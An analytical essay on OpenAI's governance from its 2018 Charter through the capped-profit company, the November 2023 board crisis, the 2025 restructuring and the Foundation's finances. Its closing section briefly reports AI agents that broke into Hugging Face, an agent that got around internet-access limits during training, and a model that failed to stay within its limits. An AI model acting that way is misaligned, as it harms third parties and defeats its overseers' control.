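There is a stronger case that Sutskever sincerely changed his mind about how to pursue the mission. He worried about the mission throughout and said he could be happy with a nonprofit. Altman is the hardest to judge. He defended the nonprofit to Musk in September, but by November he was willing to arrange a b-corp to keep Brockman and Sutskever happy. We also have much less of his private writing from these months than of Brockman's.

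Founders who have changed their minds only about the means should also be willing to tell their donors so. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left, Altman told Microsoft about plans for "a new commercial venture" selling AI hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Altman did send Musk draft terms for the new company that August, and Musk didn't reply.

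## Capped profit and nonprofit control at OpenAI, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI announced the new company seven months after Altman sent Musk draft terms for it. The company would have to serve the purpose OpenAI had set out in its April 2018 Charter.

### The Charter

OpenAI declares in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Someone with a fiduciary duty, such as a trustee or company director, manages other people's affairs and must put those people's interests first. Humanity can't sue OpenAI, so in practice the directors would judge whether they were meeting this duty, and only the attorneys general could check.

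The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

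OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping this promise. But it risked little by making it in 2018, when few people thought any lab was two years from AGI, and the promise lets OpenAI decide whether a rival qualifies. If a rival believed it had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could put the chance at 40%, or conclude that the rival was careless about safety, and keep competing without breaking the promise.

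OpenAI's directors came closest to this in November 2023, when they approached Dario Amodei about merging with Anthropic and he declined. But they were looking for someone to replace Altman, not responding to a breakthrough at Anthropic. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes the new principles that Altman published that year. According to index.vn, these leave out the promise to step aside.

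OpenAI was more candid about openness in the Charter, where it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. Sutskever had told his colleagues roughly the same thing privately in 2016. Researchers who joined after the Charter was published in April 2018 could have known this before they accepted the job.

### The 2019 company

OpenAI named the new company OpenAI LP. The letters stand for limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share the profits without running it. OpenAI (2019) explained the arrangement in its announcement of 11 March:

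- The original nonprofit was the general partner, and its board controlled the company.
- OpenAI LP employed most of the staff, about 100 people.
- Investors and employees were the limited partners. The first investors included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation.

OpenAI later added a subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft invested. By 2023, a holding company owned by staff and other investors held most of the subsidiary, and Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole structure.

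Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if it cost them their whole financial stake. OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork. In the operating agreement for OpenAI Global, LLC, it also warned investors that they might lose everything and would be wise to treat their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The company had no obligation to make a profit and could reinvest all its cash.

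On paper, this was a stronger commitment than a public benefit corporation makes, because OpenAI had to put the mission first rather than balance it against shareholders' interests. But Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring plans, points out that OpenAI created this duty by contract. The parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, so the duty would last only as long as the nonprofit's board insisted on it.

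OpenAI also tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Those who did couldn't vote on matters where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

OpenAI didn't promise that this structure would be permanent. It said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" but only "hopeful" that the structure would last until the mission was complete, and it warned that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". Both founders with a sincere aim and a revisable structure and founders who already hoped to loosen the terms would have wanted to say this.

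### How the profit cap worked

Each investor could receive up to a fixed multiple of the money they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for its first investors. If someone invests *I*, the multiple is *c*, and the stake would produce *V* without a cap, then:

Investor receives the smaller of *V* and *c* × *I*

Nonprofit receives *V* − *c* × *I*, or zero if that is negative

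In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. The table shows how the cap would divide the proceeds.

| What the stake would produce | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The nonprofit gets nothing even if an early investor makes 50 times their money. If the company was worth $1 billion when the first investors bought in and never sold another share, it would have to be worth more than $100 billion before the cap limited their returns. Every later share sale dilutes the early investors, which raises that threshold. In November 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT, a planned share sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

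Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared a 100-fold return to what early investors in a very successful startup make. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) quotes an Observer article that called the profit cap so high that "it might as well not exist".

That criticism is fair for most outcomes, but much of an investment's expected value can come from the rare ones. Suppose a $10 million stake has a 90% chance of producing nothing, a 9% chance of producing $200 million and a 1% chance of producing $3 billion. On average it produces $48 million. The cap matters only in the last case, where the nonprofit receives the $2 billion above the cap. A 1% chance of $2 billion is worth $20 million on average, about 42% of the total.

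How much investors and staff gave up by accepting the profit cap depends on how successful they expected OpenAI to be. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed them, and anyone who believed this was giving a great deal to the nonprofit. But people who privately expected an ordinary successful startup were giving up almost nothing, so accepting the cap isn't good evidence of sincerity on its own.

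The nonprofit was also last in line for OpenAI's profits. Accounts of the payment order are second-hand, but according to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, the earliest investors and employees came first, followed by Microsoft. OpenAI told investors in documents that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive at most about $100 billion, according to a press report quoted in Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. If both accounts are right, the nonprofit would have received little until OpenAI had paid out roughly $100 billion in profits, and in 2023 the company was heading for about $1 billion in revenue.

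### How OpenAI loosened the cap

In 2019 OpenAI expected later investors to get lower caps on their returns, and at first they apparently did. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that argues OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". He seems to have meant the cap for new investments.

But The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compound, the cap would be about 6.2 times as high after ten years. Once an investor's stake had reached the cap, the nonprofit would gain only if the stake grew by more than 20% a year. Few large companies grow that fast for long, so the cap might never limit investors' returns.

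Raising the profit cap on existing investments brought in no new capital by itself. OpenAI may have agreed to it to persuade investors to invest again, but it still transferred a possible future benefit from the charity to investors. The change never had time to matter much, because OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary stock in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### Microsoft's money and its licence

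Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an additional sum in 2021 and another $10 billion in 2023. Its total backing was about $13.75 billion by October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*. That leaves about $2.75 billion for the 2021 investment and any smaller additions.

In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising its technology and received a share of future profits. Feldman and colleagues put this share at up to 75% until Microsoft had recovered its investment. Tufts University's Fletcher School notes that Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board. It also gives Microsoft's profit cap as 100 times its initial investment, but this is doubtful because a cap that high on the first $1 billion alone would have used up the whole $100 billion that OpenAI's documents allowed for all the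 early investors. Fortune (2019) also reported that Microsoft wasn't part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps.

The deal changed OpenAI's plans. In March 2019 OpenAI had said it could build the most value by working exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products", and it hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to make a return. By July it was planning to license its technology through Microsoft. Brockman told Fortune that this was consistent with the founding philosophy, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license anything and wouldn't do so if it went against the mission.

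Three years later, commercial targets had become much more prominent. In September 2022 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management. She wrote that $100 million in revenue was the company's most cited goal, and that Altman's position was "it didn't matter how we got to this number". *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the document, which emerged at the trial. A revenue target is hard to reconcile with an option to license technology only when that served the mission, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had dropped its mission, since its leaders argued that revenue paid for the research.

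Microsoft's licence excluded AGI. VentureBeat explained that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft would then have no rights to the new system. Microsoft had no seat on the six-person board, so a majority of directors could deny it what might be the most valuable technology OpenAI ever made.

An undisclosed agreement from 2023 greatly weakened the exclusion. According to the report that Willison quotes, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the $100 billion in profits owed to its early investors. The Charter instead defines AGI by the work it can do. If competition pushed prices down, a system could outperform most workers without earning $100 billion, and Microsoft would keep its rights to it. Willison concludes that the companies abandoned the exclusion entirely in April 2026.

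The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at Musk's trial that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2023 deal without properly evaluating what it got in return. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinion on facts they asked him to assume. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether a lack of money was stopping it from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more. He was right that a very rich charity can still have sold something too cheaply, but he didn't put a figure on what the nonprofit had lost.

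### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without notice or a formal meeting. Hoffman, Zilis and a former congressman, Will Hurd, had left the board earlier in 2023, reducing it from nine members to six and the majority needed from five votes to four. The remaining members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora.

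On 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the dismissal only minutes before Altman did.

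By 18 November, Nadella had asked Microsoft's lawyers to draw up papers for a new company for OpenAI's departing staff, according to California Insider. He testified that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining a competitor, Courthouse News reported.

On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. It also gave a slightly fuller explanation, saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". The next day Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there, and Nadella offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI.

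OpenAI's employees then threatened in a letter to accept his offer unless the board resigned. By one count, 745 of about 770 employees signed it, while Field puts the number of signers at more than 750. Either way, about 97% of the staff signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal four days earlier.

Altman returned on 22 November, five days after the announcement, but he and Brockman stayed off the board, and he agreed to an investigation of his conduct. D'Angelo remained a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he became a director again. OpenAI didn't publish a written report of the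 findings.

### The directors' reasons

The directors gave much fuller explanations later. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT or about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But her account of the release agrees with that of Toner, who had no comparable tie to Musk.

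McCauley testified that when she joined the board in 2018 she was "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's nonprofit structure, which she believed could "resist pressure from investors". But the directors depended on the company's leaders to keep them informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Like Toner, she complained that Altman resisted oversight.

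Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty and had talked to Murati "for a long time" about removing him. He put the evidence in a 52-page document for the board. He said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

Murati supplied many of the screenshots and messages behind Sutskever's document. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. But she described her concerns as "completely management related", and she had wanted him to stay. Altman defended himself on the stand as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

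These witnesses agree much more about Altman's candour than about any particular danger from OpenAI's models. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely claiming that it didn't need one. Murati gave a milder account, in which what Altman and another executive had said didn't match, so she made sure the model went through the review board.

However, the directors could have a reason connected with the mission without identifying a dangerous model. Nonprofit control of OpenAI consisted of a few part-time directors supervising a company they knew mostly through its executives. If the chief executive misled them, they couldn't tell whether he was putting the mission first.

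### Why the directors lost

Many observers concluded that the structure had failed. Aspan (2023) argued in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* that the side with the money usually wins. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the nonprofit "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company now effectively controlled the charity.

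The directors had formal control of OpenAI, but their decision to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 lasted less than a week. The 2019 rules kept directors with financial stakes from voting on conflicts, but didn't address the financial interests of the people whose cooperation the board needed. Staff had shares whose value depended on OpenAI's commercial success. Microsoft had no vote, but it had the money and computing power to hire all of them.

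Still, the nonprofit kept its legal powers, and investors evidently thought these mattered. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, the investors could treat the money as debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit company. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, the investors' wish to end the nonprofit's control suggests that they placed a high value on that control. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, told Transformer that OpenAI had "very carefully structured" its legal arrangements to protect it. But effective control also depends on who the directors are. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

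Another explanation is that the structure was sound and the directors used it badly. The Economist called the dismissal "amateurish", and Nadella told the court it was "amateur city". The directors gave almost no reasons, surprised their largest investor and went through two interim chief executives in three days. They made Murati interim chief executive without securing her support. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision and was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that the outcome depended on her.

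If the board had published Sutskever's evidence on the first day, some employees might not have signed the letter. The directors may have had reasons to withhold it, since Toner said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. But publishing it might not have changed the outcome, because Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both ended up supporting Altman's return.

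Murati explained in court that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She could consistently believe both that Altman was deceptive and that removing him would destroy the company. If even people who accepted much of the board's case thought enforcing it would do too much damage, poor communication was not the board's only problem. The board's mistakes probably made its defeat faster and more complete, but it would have struggled to keep Altman out even without them.

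It is also possible that the staff were defending the mission as they saw it. They wrote that the board's process had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They hadn't seen the evidence, so a researcher who cared a great deal about safety could reasonably have concluded that the board was acting recklessly. Many of them posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and if they believed this, they would have cared more about keeping the team together than about who controlled it.

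Their proposed move to Microsoft is harder to explain on this view. Microsoft is an ordinary company whose directors have no duty to the Charter, so employees who thought nonprofit control was essential to the mission would have found it a strange place to go. The directors, by contrast, seem to have been willing to lose the company to keep Altman from controlling AGI. Murati texted him that they "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi", but her message is a second-hand account from the middle of a crisis and may not be accurate.

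### Why staff equity makes the letter hard to interpret

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell some of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the sale, which valued the company at $86 billion. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

An engineer with $2 million in OpenAI shares would have signed the letter if she cared only about the mission and thought Altman's team was the best hope for it. She would also have signed if she cared only about money, because her shares might be worth very little once her colleagues left. Even if she suspected that the board was right, she might have signed because almost everyone she worked with had, including Murati.

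Some illustrative numbers show how little we can learn from the signatures. Suppose half the staff care mainly about the mission and half mainly about money, and that 95% of the first group and 99% of the second sign. The probability that a randomly chosen signer cares mainly about the mission is then:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49

We would have said 0.5 before seeing the signature. We can infer from the almost unanimous support how strong Altman's position was, but very little about why people supported him.

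Signing also cost employees much less than leaving would have. Those who moved to Microsoft might have lost much of the value of their OpenAI shares, but those who signed would keep their jobs and shares if the threat worked. Because it did work, nobody found out how many would have left.

The choices of people whose financial interests differed from their colleagues' would be more informative. New employees who hadn't yet earned any shares had less to lose if the company collapsed, so their signatures are somewhat better evidence of loyalty to Altman or the mission. Unless they were on holiday, the 20 or so employees who didn't sign resisted both a financial incentive and pressure from their colleagues.

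## What OpenAI's charity kept in the 2025 restructuring

A year after OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back, the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control. Investors wanted a conventional company with ordinary shares. The directors couldn't simply give them one, because a charity controlled OpenAI.

### Why control is hard to price

A charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose. Its directors may sell them, but only for a fair price, and they must spend the proceeds on the same purpose. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in the 1990s, regulators made it endow two health foundations with around $3 billion.

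OpenAI's nonprofit had holdings that were harder to value than a health insurer, which an appraiser can value by looking at the price of similar companies. It held a small part of the company's equity and a claim on profits above the investors' caps. It also had the right to run the business, and that right had no obvious market price. Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company, but nobody could say with confidence how much extra was right for OpenAI. If the company were worth $300 billion, control alone would be worth $60 billion at a 20% premium and $90 billion at 30%.

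Money may also be a poor substitute for control. A charity that sells its hospital can pay for patients' care elsewhere. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and if it sold control of OpenAI, it couldn't use the proceeds to buy the power to stop a dangerous model at another leading lab. Someone who thinks this power matters could reasonably say that no price is fair, but a modest price might be acceptable to those who concluded from Sam Altman's firing and return in November 2023 that the nonprofit could never use it.

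The nonprofit's directors also oversaw the company, which put them on both sides of the deal and made outside review important. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### From the first plan to the final one

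OpenAI's investors made their funding conditional on a restructuring, including the $6.6 billion it raised in October 2024. A year later, the Japanese investor SoftBank approved $22.5 billion on the condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, according to press reports cited in SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI needed the money, but it agreed to these terms before it had permission to restructure.

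On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published its plan. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. The press put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculated that this was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

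In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, more than three times the reported figure. The board unanimously rejected the offer within days, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale. Musk was suing OpenAI and owned a competitor, so he stood to gain from making the restructuring more expensive even if he never expected to buy anything.

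Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the charity's assets was still awkward for the board, because directors who refused it would struggle to explain why they would part with the same assets for $30 billion. They had a good reason to refuse, since selling to a rival might not have served the mission. But if control was too important to sell to the highest bidder, it is hard to see why the charity should have given it up under OpenAI's own plan.

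In April a group of former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their open letter began the Not For Private Gain campaign. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, although ordinary stock would still replace the capped stakes. In September OpenAI said that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and that the new company's charter would require safety decisions to follow the mission.

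The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. OpenAI doesn't seriously dispute this. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes after talking to the two attorneys general and was better for it.

OpenAI's leaders had proposed to end the nonprofit's control, so the nonprofit's survival is weak evidence that they were committed to it. It is much better evidence that founding OpenAI as a charity in 2015 constrained them ten years later. Charity status gave the attorneys general authority over the restructuring, whereas the founders of an ordinary startup would have needed only their shareholders' consent.

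### The terms of the deal

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The table compares the final terms with the old structure and the plan OpenAI abandoned. It is based mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | Before (2019 to 2025) | Plan of December 2024 | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
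| Mission and profit | The mission comes first | Directors balance the two, at best | The mission comes first in safety and security decisions; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right for the nonprofit | No special right beyond its power over safety and over directors |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity (as reported in 2023) and all profits above the caps | About $30 billion (as reported) | 26% of the equity and a warrant |

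The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI contains these terms.

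The Foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N stock. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a weakening of its rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal, but he cannot veto it. If he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

Other shareholders also have some power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would need a third of the votes to block a removal by itself, and it has never held that many shares in the new company. But the Foundation, not the other shareholders, would choose the replacement.

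### The same people on two boards

Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

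The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is less useful than it sounds, because almost all of them also sit on the Foundation's board. If they approved a deal that brought in money but harmed the mission, the Foundation's board would have to act against its own members. When they act as directors of the company, they must now consider shareholders as well as the mission.

California requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The training may help directors who are unsure what the law expects, but it won't help much if a director believes that whatever is good for the company is good for humanity.

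The overlap might also protect OpenAI's executives. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that in February 2025 OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover by Musk. If the nonprofit's directors are mainly loyal to the company, the nonprofit's control shields them and the managers from large shareholders such as Microsoft but does little for the public.

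### The rule for safety decisions

The most important concession the attorneys general won was on safety. When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Directors of a normal public benefit corporation may consider lost sales when deciding whether to run more safety tests, but OpenAI's directors may not.

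In practice, directors may still find a way to consider shareholders' interests. OpenAI has long argued that revenue pays for the research its mission depends on. A director who believes this could vote to release a model now because a delay would weaken OpenAI, and a weaker OpenAI would be worse for humanity. It would be very hard to prove in court that such a director was really thinking of the shareholders.

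The rule also leaves out much of what OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission. A company could follow the rule whenever it released a model and still spend heavily on lobbying against a law that would make every lab safer.

Kolter's committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, in line with its practice before the restructuring. But a September 2024 document setting out the committee's powers wasn't public when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal, so outsiders couldn't tell exactly what that practice was. Not For Private Gain also doubted that part-time directors could supervise a company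 with thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

### Critics and the attorneys general

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. But the nonprofit's directors did try to assert control in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive. They failed because of the staff's equity and the company's dependence on Microsoft, and the new terms address neither.

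The former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain thought the deal was contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. They most regretted that the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI. Under the new agreement, Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032, and an independent panel verifies whether OpenAI has built AGI (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit's board used to make that judgement by itself.

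Rose Chan Loui argued, in discussing the founders' emails, that OpenAI shouldn't be free to abandon a purpose it had used to recruit. Her argument also applies to the restructuring. A researcher who joined because a nonprofit ran OpenAI now works for a company whose directors put the mission first only in some decisions. The Foundation's $130 billion doesn't compensate that researcher, because the charity's wealth wasn't the reason for joining.

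Jennings replied to such criticism that, after "a long and intensive negotiation", she had secured a structure that puts safety first. Her office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Taylor called the result the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry".

The attorneys general can make a good case that they achieved more through the agreement than they would have in court. A lawsuit could have taken years, and they might have lost. They now have written commitments to enforce, and OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. But the California Attorney General relied on information from OpenAI and expressly assumed that it was accurate and complete. The agreement will protect the public only if current officials and their successors keep checking on OpenAI.

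### What the stake is worth

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, when the company was valued at about $500 billion. Since then, the stake has shrunk as a percentage but risen in value.

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, a figure that includes the new money, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026). The new investors therefore owned 122/852 of the company, or 14.3%, and everyone else's share shrank to 85.7% of what it had been:

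Foundation's new share = 26% × 0.857 ≈ 22.3%

Value = 22.3% × $852 billion ≈ $190 billion

If the Foundation's exact stake was 26.3% and OpenAI rounded it down to 26%, the stake after the share sale would be 22.5%, worth $192 billion. Multiplying the new valuation by the old 26% gives about $222 billion, which is about $30 billion too high because it ignores the shares OpenAI had just sold.

| Date | Company's valuation | Foundation's share | Value of the stake |
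|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | About 22% | About $190 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion (reported, unconfirmed) | About 22% | About $275 billion |

The 2026 shares are estimates that do not account for any stock OpenAI has issued to staff or used to buy other companies. The November valuation comes from a Bloomberg report relayed in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

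Selling new shares at a fair price doesn't make existing owners poorer, because the company receives the cash. In March the Foundation ended up with a smaller share of a company that was $122 billion richer. But it lost some voting power, and would need more votes from other shareholders to protect a director from removal.

The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That would take growth of about 16.6% a year. The Foundation's tax filing valued a right to further shares, presumably this warrant, at $26.8 billion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed when caution might serve the public better. The Foundation's ordinary shares create a similar conflict, since they also lose value if the safety committee holds back a profitable model.

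Whether the charity got a fair price depends on how much one expected OpenAI to produce for its owners. If that was eventually $500 billion, and the caps were too high to limit anyone's return, the nonprofit's old 2% would have brought it $10 billion, compared with $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion and the caps limited everyone else to $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old terms. A 26% stake would give it only $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added.

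The charity therefore did well out of the exchange if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but badly if OpenAI transforms the economy, as its leaders have long told the public to expect. If they are right, they persuaded the charity to give up the more valuable claim, although the higher caps that OpenAI had planned from 2025 might have removed much of that value.

### What the Foundation has paid out

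The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. When the restructuring closed, it announced a $25 billion commitment, with no timetable, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for technical work on reducing AI's risks.

The OpenAI Foundation's actual spending started small. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025 and another $9.5 million later, completing a $50 million pledge. It committed a further $50 million to the fund for 2026. The later recipients include Dollar For, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs.

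In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). This is already a better record than OpenAI's original funders had after four years, when they had delivered at most 13% of the $1 billion they had pledged.

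One billion dollars is still very little for such a rich charity, about 0.6% of the $167 billion the Foundation held at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be more than $8 billion, but the rule doesn't apply because it isn't legally a private foundation. It also had good reasons to start slowly, since nearly all its wealth is in shares with no public market and it had few staff to decide where the money should go. In an undated recruitment notice, the Foundation describes its team as "still small" and advertises more than 20 jobs.

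The Foundation says in the same notice that it operates independently of the company. Its AI resilience programme is a harder test of that claim than its medical grants, because research on model safety could expose faults in OpenAI's products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the programme. He knows the technology far better than most grant-makers, but he would be judging research that might embarrass his former colleagues. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the medical programme, came from an outside grant-maker, Coefficient Giving.

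Medical grants do benefit humanity, but any charity with money could make them. OpenAI's founders said they needed a special structure because of what AGI might do, and grants for Alzheimer's research can't replace the ability to decide how OpenAI develops AGI.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI stopped work several times for safety reasons. In July its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

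In September another agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

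The two-week pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are some evidence that OpenAI's mission was more than a pretext, but a company interested only in profit might have done the same. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another business, and a second attack could have led to lawsuits, stricter laws and the loss of large customers. The shelving is better evidence than the pause because OpenAI gave up a planned product, although it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

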